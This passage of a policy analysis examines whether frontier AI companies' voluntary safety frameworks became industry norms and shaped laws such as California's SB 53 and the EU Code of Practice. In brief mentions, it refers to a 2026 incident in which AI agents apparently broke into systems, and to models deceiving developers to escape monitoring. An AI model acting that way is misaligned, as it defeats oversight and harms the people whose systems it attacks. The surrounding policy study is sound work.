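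The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), issued just before the summit, sets out nine practices that such policies might contain. Many leading companies had already agreed to six of them in their July 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House. One of the other three is "responsible capability scaling", which involves setting risk thresholds, deciding in advance on safeguards for each, and preparing to pause if the safeguards are not ready.

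This is close to the policy that Anthropic had published in September and METR had promoted. The government said it had collected practices that some developers were already using, along with ideas from academia and civil society, so it may have passed Anthropic's and METR's idea on to the rest of the industry. If so, Anthropic's example influenced other companies, but they may have acted because a government asked rather than because their rivals expected it. If drafts of the document from before 19 September 2023 already contained thresholds and pauses, the government probably got the idea elsewhere, perhaps from the same people who advised Anthropic.

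The evidence for a common cause is stronger for the later frameworks. All nine appeared after the Seoul summit, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline. Pressure from recruits and customers does not obviously explain why three large companies published in the same month. That pressure might still have affected their decisions to sign, or the effort they put into the documents.

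Companies that did not sign the Seoul commitments provide a rough comparison. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, examined eight developers for its AI Safety Index and found no published framework at two non-signatories, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Both compete with American developers and could read their frameworks, so a rival's example was not enough to make them publish their own. The comparison is weak because Chinese companies hire from a different pool of people than American ones and answer to a different government.

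The institute didn't find a framework at Z.ai either, even though Z.ai had signed. Z.ai does, however, have a written policy of telling a regulator if a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk. A count of published frameworks would leave out this policy, and would include frameworks that companies ignored on the same terms as those they followed.

Counting promises would give a similarly misleading picture of outside evaluators' access. OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators employee-like access, but then gave at least one much narrower access. By then the White House accord was also encouraging outside scrutiny, so imitating Anthropic was not the only possible reason for OpenAI's programme.

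### Whether companies do what they promise

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen companies that had signed the July 2023 commitments by 2024. It used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments and gave credit for behaviour that the companies had publicly disclosed. The mean score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%.

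Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with a mean of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen got zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, and a company might protect its weights well without describing how. The scores are therefore better evidence about openness than about security. They also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody scored the same companies before July 2023.

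No developer received more than a C+ overall in the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute also compared how the five published frameworks in its sample assign responsibility. At OpenAI, an internal group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee can reverse their decisions. The institute couldn't tell which leaders at Meta would be responsible, and found no oversight body in xAI's framework. xAI also leaves open the possibility that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies. It would be hard to show that a company had broken such a rule.

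Companies' own records show that they follow much of a framework where it is specific. For GPT-5, OpenAI documented that its advisory group had reviewed the test results, concluded that the "thinking" version reached the High threshold, and examined safeguards that outsiders had tried to break. Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The missing techniques matter more than the delay, because leaving them out could make a model look less capable than it is.

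Compliance required little sacrifice in these cases. OpenAI gave up more in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and the early findings about Astra. Besides its two-week pause in one kind of training, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. But OpenAI had just suffered a serious incident, and it did not mention in its announcement what other developers do or expect, so there is little reason to attribute the delay to a norm.

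### Exceptions for competitors

Before 2026, several companies had already decided to make their commitments conditional on what their rivals did. METR had suggested an emergency exception in its original proposal, and the second version of Anthropic's policy contained one. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards and this created a serious risk, because Anthropic would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

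Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures in its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI took a similar position in April. According to Fortune, it would consider releasing a model with a "critical" level of risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

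Meta's threshold could have a similar effect, although it does not mention competitors' conduct. If a rival's model already made an attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model did not "uniquely enable" it. OpenAI could not make this argument under its 2021 baseline, because that baseline stays the same whatever other companies release later.

These exceptions have a reasonable purpose. A company that holds back while others release equally dangerous models may lose its influence without making anyone safer. But they also let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else. If three companies each promise to keep a safeguard unless a rival drops it, then once one company drops it, the other two are free to do the same.

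### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

The most severe test of the norm so far came from Anthropic, the company that started it. Anthropic's original policy committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of the policy. Risk Reports, the safety roadmap and the industry-wide recommendations replaced it.

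Anthropic justified giving up the pledge as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the others would determine the pace of development and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, and the pledge had never forced it to stop.

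Anthropic still promises to meet its industry-wide standard when it has a clear lead, delaying if necessary. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong argument that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, it also promises to match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so but won't necessarily delay.

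The promise to match all competitors is close to a written norm, but its condition is difficult to meet. If Anthropic has four competitors, all of them careful, and a 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each, its chance of getting strong evidence about all four is only 24% (0.7 to the fourth power), assuming the chances are independent. At 95% for each competitor, it would be 81%. Published risk assessments and outside evaluators could therefore support a norm even if they never found a violation, because they would let careful companies recognise one another.

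If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a model mainly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the policy also requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report. Where Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high, it must use the report to compare its safeguards with competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Karnofsky defended the revision by arguing that a rigid promise is useful only if a company can say in advance when keeping it would be right. He could imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but they would depend on the political climate and on whether others found the evidence of danger convincing. In early 2026, he expected a lone pause to make Anthropic look alarmist and to help its rivals raise money and recruit. Some rivals were close behind and would have treated the pause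 as an opportunity. He also thought it better for regulators to know that companies weren't planning to stop on their own.

Critics mostly object to how Anthropic presented the old policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, though it was right to admit this in advance. The evidence includes a comment in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rebuked a critic for saying the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger called the conditions "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound them.

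Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the policy drew its lines, not promising that the lines would never move, and the policy did always allow for revision. But Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, supports the new version and still concedes that the company and many of its staff, himself included, made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He also accepts that the policy played some part in recruitment. Because these admissions go against his own interest, they make the charge of misleading presentation difficult to dismiss.

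The two sides agree on more than the word "betrayal" suggests. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants the company held to account for having made the promise. They still disagree about what a voluntary commitment is for. thezvi thinks public anger enforces these commitments, because a company that expects it has a reason to keep its word. Karnofsky wants people to judge a revision on its merits, without assuming that any loosening is bad. The critics' anger may help protect the commitments companies make, but it may also lead them to make fewer.

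The pause commitment had not become a norm by the time Anthropic dropped it. Eight companies had written conditions for halting development, but according to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Companies probably didn't expect one another to do something that two of their leaders had suggested was impossible. The exceptions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind predated version 3.0, so Anthropic's revision can't have caused them. OpenAI's delays in August 2026 show that at least one rival did not take the revision as permission to continue regardless.

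### What later revisions could show

The most informative revisions will come from companies whose models are near a threshold. A company far from one can keep a promise to stop without giving anything up, so its unchanged text reveals little. If a company close to a threshold kept its conditions for halting development after a rival had dropped them, and its internal records showed that other developers' expectations were a reason, the norm would have affected a decision that required a real sacrifice. If several companies instead removed their conditions soon after Anthropic did and cited its example, that would be evidence that they watched one another but that the norm was too weak to hold once one company abandoned it.

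Additions could be just as useful as evidence. If the five companies that had stated no intention to draw out a model's full abilities added such a statement when no law required it and no summit was approaching, imitation would explain the change better than it explains the frameworks of February 2025. An investigator would then have to check whether the testers had changed their methods, because a sentence about thorough testing is easy to copy.

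A binding norm should also lead companies to reverse a change that their peers or the public condemn. Anthropic has made small changes of this kind. In April 2026, after readers asked for clarification, it added a sentence to its policy saying that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic said the sentence did not significantly change the policy, and the sentence did not restore the obligation to pause. Later that month, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. This change was more substantial, but Anthropic may have already planned it.

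In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise its Preparedness Framework to include the stricter monitoring and security it had introduced that summer. It is not yet clear whether rivals will adopt similar safeguards. The monitoring takes a good deal of extra computing, which gives them a reason not to copy it. If they adopt it anyway, without an incident of their own or an order from a regulator, that will be much stronger evidence of a norm than the number of published frameworks.

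## Supplying a template for California's SB 53 and other American laws

A norm lasts only while companies expect one another to follow it, whereas a law requires a company to keep up a practice even if its rivals drop it. Voluntary frameworks could help lawmakers pass such a law by showing what a requirement might look like and making it harder for companies to argue that nobody could meet it. This lowers risk only if lawmakers draw on the frameworks, the law passes partly for that reason, and companies then act more safely than they would have without the law.

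California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the best American test of whether voluntary frameworks serve as a template for law. The legislature kept a detailed record of how the text changed, so readers can see which parts came from company practice and which probably did not.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener first tried to regulate the most powerful models with SB 1047, a bill in the 2024 session. According to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety and security protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state board to oversee developers.

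Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, applied strict standards even to basic uses, and lacked an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. But he agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols, and he convened a group of experts to advise on a replacement. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the group published in June 2025, set out principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify.'"

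Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January, according to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. In July its official subject line was still "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers" (CalCompute is a planned public computing cluster). This suggests that legislators later added the requirement to publish a framework, perhaps only after the experts had reported. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

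### The ten subjects

The law's main duties fall on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects.

METR's comparison of twelve company frameworks gives a rough idea of how much of this was already common. METR made the comparison in December 2025, after Newsom had signed the bill but before it took effect, so a few companies could have revised their frameworks with the law in mind.

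| Subject in SB 53 | Closest element in METR's comparison | Frameworks with that element |
|---|---|---|
| National and international standards and industry best practices | None | – |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 |
| Mitigations that follow from the assessments | Safeguards for released models | 12 of 12 |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | Conditions for halting deployment (a partial match) | 9 of 12 |
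| Use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations | None | – |
| Updates to the framework | A process for updating the policy | 12 of 12 |
| Security of unreleased model weights | Protection of model weights | 11 of 12 |
| Response to critical safety incidents | None | – |
| Internal governance | Accountability arrangements | 12 of 12 |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models | None | – |

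For five of the ten subjects, at least nine companies had adopted a close counterpart. Some companies may also have addressed subjects that have no match in the table. For instance, OpenAI's Critical threshold calls for safeguards during development, when only OpenAI is using the model.

SB 53 omits some common elements of the frameworks. It does not specifically require a testing schedule, conditions for halting development, or an intention to draw out a model's full abilities. A company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, but it does not have to name any result that would stop the release.

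This overlap could have arisen because lawmakers borrowed the parts most common across companies' frameworks, or because lawmakers and companies consulted the same experts. The legislative record helps to distinguish between these explanations.

### Traces of company practice in the record

Section 1 of the law lists the findings that the legislature gave as its reasons for acting. In finding (l), the legislature states that the major developers have already voluntarily made the creation, use and publication of frameworks "an industry best practice". It adds that not all developers report consistently or fully enough to protect the public, and concludes that reporting must be mandatory and standardised. The legislature therefore used the frameworks as proof that the practice was feasible, and their unevenness as the reason to make it compulsory.

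In July, the bill already contained an earlier version of this finding, which referred to developers' voluntary commitments to create "safety and security protocols" and to release the results of their risk assessments. By September, the finding described what companies had done, not only what they had promised.

Finding (l) shows that legislators knew about the frameworks and thought them worth citing. It is weaker evidence that the frameworks shaped the law. Anyone who wants to impose a duty has a reason to describe it as established practice, because that makes it look moderate. The drafters could have written the finding even if they had taken every requirement from elsewhere.

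The committee's July analysis is better evidence because it explains a particular change to the bill. The bill then asked developers to describe their tests and mitigations but not their thresholds. The committee worried that this would not reveal enough about what the models could do, and it quoted two company documents in support. Google had reported in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and that a revised version might reach the critical level within months. OpenAI had written in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that several tests showed the models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

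Both companies had presented their results in terms of thresholds. The committee called thresholds "ubiquitous" among developers of such models. It favored making them compulsory because they show which risks a developer takes most seriously, and because outside experts can check the developer's report by testing a model against the same threshold. Wiener agreed to add the requirement to the bill, and the final law kept it, in simpler form, as the second of the ten subjects.

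For this one clause, the record connects company documents to a stated reason, and that reason to an amendment. This is close to what process tracing calls smoking-gun evidence, because the quotations would be hard to explain if company practice had played no part. However, the committee found both quotations in the experts' report, so the experts had already chosen which company documents to show legislators.

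The companies also influenced the bill in ways that had little to do with their frameworks. In the same amendments, Wiener limited the bill to developers with annual revenue above $100 million, a figure the committee took from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing. This was ordinary policy advocacy, which Anthropic could have done without a Responsible Scaling Policy, though its experience with one presumably made the proposal more credible.

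### Rival sources for the text

The experts' report is the most likely main source for the law. Two of the law's findings cite the report or the group behind it. One of the bill's sponsors, the Secure AI Project, wrote with a coalition of advocacy groups that the report "forms the foundation for SB 53". They traced the bill's transparency reports, incident reporting, whistleblower protections, and clauses on internal use and cybersecurity to the report. They attributed other parts of the required protocol to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that the report cites prominently.

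The sponsors needed Newsom's signature, so they had good reason to emphasise a report he had commissioned. Still, their account fits the table well. The report recommended outside assessment and incident reporting and discussed the risks of internal use, which are three of the four subjects with no counterpart in METR's comparison.

The idea of requiring developers to write safety protocols predates the report. SB 1047 contained it in 2024, and SB 53 kept the phrase "safety and security protocol" until September 2025, when legislators replaced it with "frontier AI framework". But Anthropic and OpenAI had published their own frameworks by the end of 2023, so SB 1047 may have drawn on them. Wiener's working papers from 2023 would help settle this. If his office was planning compulsory protocols before Anthropic published its policy that September, the companies did not supply the central idea.

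The committee also names the EU's AI Act as an inspiration when discussing which developers the bill should cover. The Act treats a model as posing systemic risk by default if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California set its threshold ten times higher, the same level as in SB 1047. The Act may help explain the law's scope, but nothing in the passage suggests that it supplied the ten subjects.

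Judging from the record, company practice led directly to the clause on thresholds and gave the legislature part of its justification, but it does not explain why California decided to legislate. The legislature had already passed a stricter bill on the same subject, and Newsom had promised in his veto message that California would not abandon its responsibility. Even if no company had published a framework, California might well have passed some kind of transparency law, perhaps later or with vaguer requirements.

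### What the law added and what legislators removed

A voluntary framework binds a company only as far as its leaders, staff and critics can hold it to its word. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The July version of this clause lacked the word "comply", so the legislature strengthened the bill in at least this respect, though it weakened the bill in others. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements, including those about whether the company is following its framework, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

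When large developers release a new model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers, including those with less revenue, must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

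SB 53 does not require any particular level of safety. A company could choose a threshold so high that none of its models would reach it for years and still comply, as long as it described the threshold honestly. It may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment in February 2026.

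Earlier versions of the bill went further. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists what legislators had removed or narrowed since July to satisfy opponents. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, likewise reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. The main changes were these:

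- Yearly independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, disappeared.
- The highest penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation.
- Assessments of risk from internal use, which companies would have had to publish, became confidential summaries for the state.
- The revenue line rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Contractors lost the whistleblower protections.

SB 53's $1 million penalty now looks small beside the companies it applies to. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model for a first offence, and 30% for a repeat. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. But those penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, whereas SB 53 can penalise a company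 for failing to publish a document.

The loss of the attorney general's power to update the law may matter more over time. According to FPF's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts let the attorney general change by regulation which models and companies the law covered. Under the final version, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the legislature, which must pass a new bill to adopt them. Companies keep finding ways to train models with less computing, so a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations could soon miss dangerous models.

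Under the July amendments, a developer would have had to report to the attorney general the first time a model reached a threshold in the developer's own framework. The enacted definition of a critical safety incident leaves this out, a change that the committee's list does not single out. A developer can instead disclose the result in the report it publishes when it releases the model, which may be months after the model reached the threshold.

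### A serious incident that the law did not cover

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in 2026 was the first serious test of SB 53. The state said the incident fell below the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, but only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A break-in that hurts nobody and costs a few million dollars meets none of these criteria.

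The July version might have required OpenAI to report the incident. That text also covered a loss of control that damaged property, and it defined property to include intangible property. It is unclear whether a break-in to a company's computers would have legally qualified, but OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that it had nothing to report. Wiener draws the broader lesson that Newsom was wrong to veto SB 1047 in favour of a narrower law.

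Despite the gap, the state learned of the incident because OpenAI disclosed it itself in July. But a reporting duty exists for cases where a company would rather stay silent. A definition that misses one of the best-known AI incidents of the year will probably also miss less publicized ones.

### Enforcement so far

SB 53 gives the state no routine way to check whether a company follows its framework. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will therefore depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Whistleblowers may not help much, because the law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Outside testers and auditors have no protection under it, according to the September analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*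 (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow coverage to late amendments.

The first detailed public accusation came from outside government. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) sets out the charge. In its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet its legal duties, OpenAI promises to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI has since released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

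OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law. It tested the models against its older Preparedness Framework and published the results, but that framework has no category for loss of control. The missing assessment therefore concerns the same danger that the recent incident made prominent.

If the Midas Project is right, SB 53 has turned a company's own promise into a legal duty, as the law's supporters wanted. The law does not require risk tiers, so OpenAI could have written a lawful framework without them, and other companies might learn from the case to promise less. The case also shows that a company can use a second document to separate its legal duties from its voluntary commitments. OpenAI appears to have put more work into applying the voluntary document.

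California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been investigating OpenAI over the same incident. In late September his office served the company with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and it was also monitoring whether AI companies comply with California law more generally. In mid-November Bonta sued, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He also claims that the company is a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

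The suit should count as an effect of SB 53 only to the extent that the state relies on the law's ban on false statements, on OpenAI's duty to follow its framework, or on documents that OpenAI produced because of the law. Public nuisance is a much older legal claim, and states sued companies for deceiving the public long before AI safety frameworks existed.

### Whether the law lowers risk

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the fullest study of how California is carrying out SB 53. It describes the law as a way out of a dilemma in which lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave the public exposed. The law lets companies design their own practices but makes them disclose evidence that should help lawmakers write better rules later.

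On this view, the law is an indirect route because it lowers risk mainly through information and later laws. How well it works will depend on decisions California is still making. Ziosi and colleagues single out which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Lawmakers would learn little from a framework that describes its thresholds in one vague sentence. Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California needs better ways to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

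The Carnegie study's contributors know the law well but have ties to it. Scott Singer, the lead writer, also worked on the expert report that inspired the law. Cuéllar, who helped lead the group behind that report, contributed to the study and has since joined Anthropic. Another contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Their criticisms therefore carry more weight than their general approval of the approach.

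There is little direct evidence on safety. Companies with frameworks were already doing much of what the law requires, so the law could add most at a company that would otherwise publish nothing, or at one that wanted to stop. Anthropic raised the second possibility in its letter of support, reproduced in the September analysis, arguing that without a law, competition would give developers growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure. This is plausible, but confirming it would require finding a company that considered withdrawing its framework and kept it because of SB 53.

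From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed. A report with no incidents would be hard to interpret, because the definition of an incident excludes so much. A few incident reports describing dangerous behaviour that nobody had made public would be strong evidence that the law was giving the state new information.

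### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. Like California, both have legislated on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ziosi and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring similar approaches in the two states.

Both houses of New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act by July 2025, more than two months before Newsom signed SB 53. The finished Californian law can therefore only have influenced New York's afterwards, while the bill was waiting for the governor or through later changes. The version the legislature passed was also stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Developers would have had to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and penalties could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for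 later ones.

Counting the three state laws as separate successes for voluntary frameworks would also overstate how often lawmakers turn to company documents. If Illinois followed California, and California took its clause on thresholds from company practice, then the frameworks influenced Illinois only through SB 53, and Illinois might not have acted if California hadn't.

Congress had passed no comparable law by September 2026. In an executive order that month, Newsom complained of its inaction and saw no prospect of improvement. ARI argued in November 2025 against using SB 53 as a model for a national law, so some people had evidently considered the idea. ARI quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

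The federal government has instead relied on voluntary measures such as the White House accord. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, describes companies starting to adopt this self-regulatory scheme in October as formal investigations of them were increasing. If the federal government adopts a rule on incidents that is at least as strict as California's, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services allow companies to follow the federal rule instead.

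### Is existing practice easier to require?

Karnofsky's testbed argument was that regulators can more easily require what large developers already do. Wiener's two bills seem to support this. Newsom vetoed the first, which demanded much more than companies were doing, and a year later signed the second, SB 53, which mostly did not. In its letter, Anthropic welcomed SB 53 because it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many of its rivals already followed, and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The sponsors also assured legislators that the requirements were minimal compared with what companies were doing voluntarily.

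But SB 53 was also much cheaper to comply with, and companies usually resist cheap requirements less, whether or not they already follow them. Researchers can separate the two explanations by looking at practices that are either familiar or cheap, but not both.

Conditions for halting development were familiar, since eight of METR's twelve frameworks had them, but they could be very costly. The law does not ask for them. Incident reports to a state office were new, and these survived, though in a narrower form. Both examples suggest that cost mattered more than familiarity. A third points the other way. In July Wiener agreed that developers should disclose whether they could promptly shut down their models. This would have cost them almost nothing, and it is not among the ten subjects in the final law. (It may have worried companies for another reason, since a company that admits it can't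 shut down a model invites a law requiring it to.)

The main business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, also opposed the September version of SB 53 unless legislators amended it further, even though publishing a framework was already familiar practice. They objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, and argued that the law should cover risky models from small developers too. They did not claim that publishing a framework was unworkable, so existing practice may have narrowed the dispute to penalties, deadlines and scope, which would be a modest achievement.

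Newsom's veto message for SB 1047 does little to explain why he later signed SB 53. One of his main objections was that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, yet SB 53 uses the same computing threshold, and its main duties apply only to companies that also have $500 million in revenue. The experts' report may have given him the empirical basis he had asked for, or he may have preferred a milder law.

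Anthropic's gloomy assessment of the political climate in Washington in February 2026 suggests a limit to the testbed idea. In such a climate, a practice could be familiar, cheap and popular with developers and still not become federal law. Karnofsky had allowed for this possibility.

Events in the following months suggest that incidents can change the political climate faster than frameworks can. In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills to build up independent checks on AI. One creates a way to certify organisations that verify the safety of models, and the other regulates AI auditors. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) followed on 18 September. In it, Newsom cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, AI agents that had defeated companies' security and hacked other companies, and calls from within the industry for stricter rules. He asked officials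 for advice on placing independent verifiers inside companies, having outsiders verify the frameworks, requiring a "kill switch", and widening the definition of a reportable incident.

Officials answered in November with proposals that go well beyond voluntary practice. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes their recommendation that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its successors. Several of these proposals revive ideas that California had rejected earlier.

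| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required level of safety | No release of models that pose an unreasonable risk | None | None | Baseline standards set by the state |
| Independent checks | Outside audits | Yearly audits from 2030 | Company describes its use of third parties | Compulsory testing and verification at every stage |
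| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | Developer discloses whether it can | Not among the ten subjects | Verified shutdown plans, and power for the state to order one |

The executive order treats voluntary practices as the floor Karnofsky had hoped for, since outsiders can verify companies' frameworks only if those frameworks exist. The November proposal for state standards would replace the companies' central choice, which is how much risk to accept. The legislature has not yet acted on either idea. If it adopts only verification, company practice will still determine the content of the law. If it adopts state standards, the drafters' notes should show whether they started from companies' published thresholds or wrote their own.

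## Supplying a template for the EU Code of Practice

Voluntary frameworks may have influenced what the EU Code of Practice says, but they can't be the reason it exists. Unlike California's legislature, which could have left AI developers alone, the European Union had already decided to regulate them before anyone began to write the Code.

### The AI Act and the Code

The AI Act became law in 2024. Its Article 55 applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. These companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against digital and physical attack.

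CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties. The Code supplies that detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, of which only the last is specific to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool, published on 10 July 2025. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, which should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must prove compliance another way.

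Each company that accepts the safety chapter must write a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it manages systemic risks, and a Model Report on each model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) compares the framework to companies' existing safety frameworks and the reports to model cards. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives the framework without redactions. Companies have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, whereas SB 53 makes publication a central duty. CSET criticises the Code's limit on publication because it keeps outsiders from judging how well companies manage risk.

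### Who wrote the safety chapter and who signed it

Three chairs led the drafting: Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist; Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament; and Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher. Six vice-chairs worked with them. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, they say the Commission appointed them as independent experts nine months earlier. AI companies, civil society groups and other experts commented on successive drafts.

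AI companies could therefore influence the chapter by sending good comments, even if they had no framework. Evidence that the drafters listened to Anthropic or Google would not show that they had used either company's published policy.

The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta said before the Code took effect that it would not sign, and it is not on the list.

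Of the twelve companies with frameworks in METR's comparison, seven have accepted the safety chapter. Magic, Naver, Meta, G42 and NVIDIA have not. Having a framework with all nine of the elements METR looked for was evidently not enough to make Meta sign. If Meta objected mainly to the rules on copyright or transparency, it could have accepted the safety chapter alone, as xAI did.

Mistral, by contrast, promised at Seoul to publish a framework and was still missing from METR's list in December 2025, but it signed the Code. If it provides a model with systemic risk, it now has to write a framework for the AI Office, even if the public never sees the full document.

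### Enforcement since August 2026

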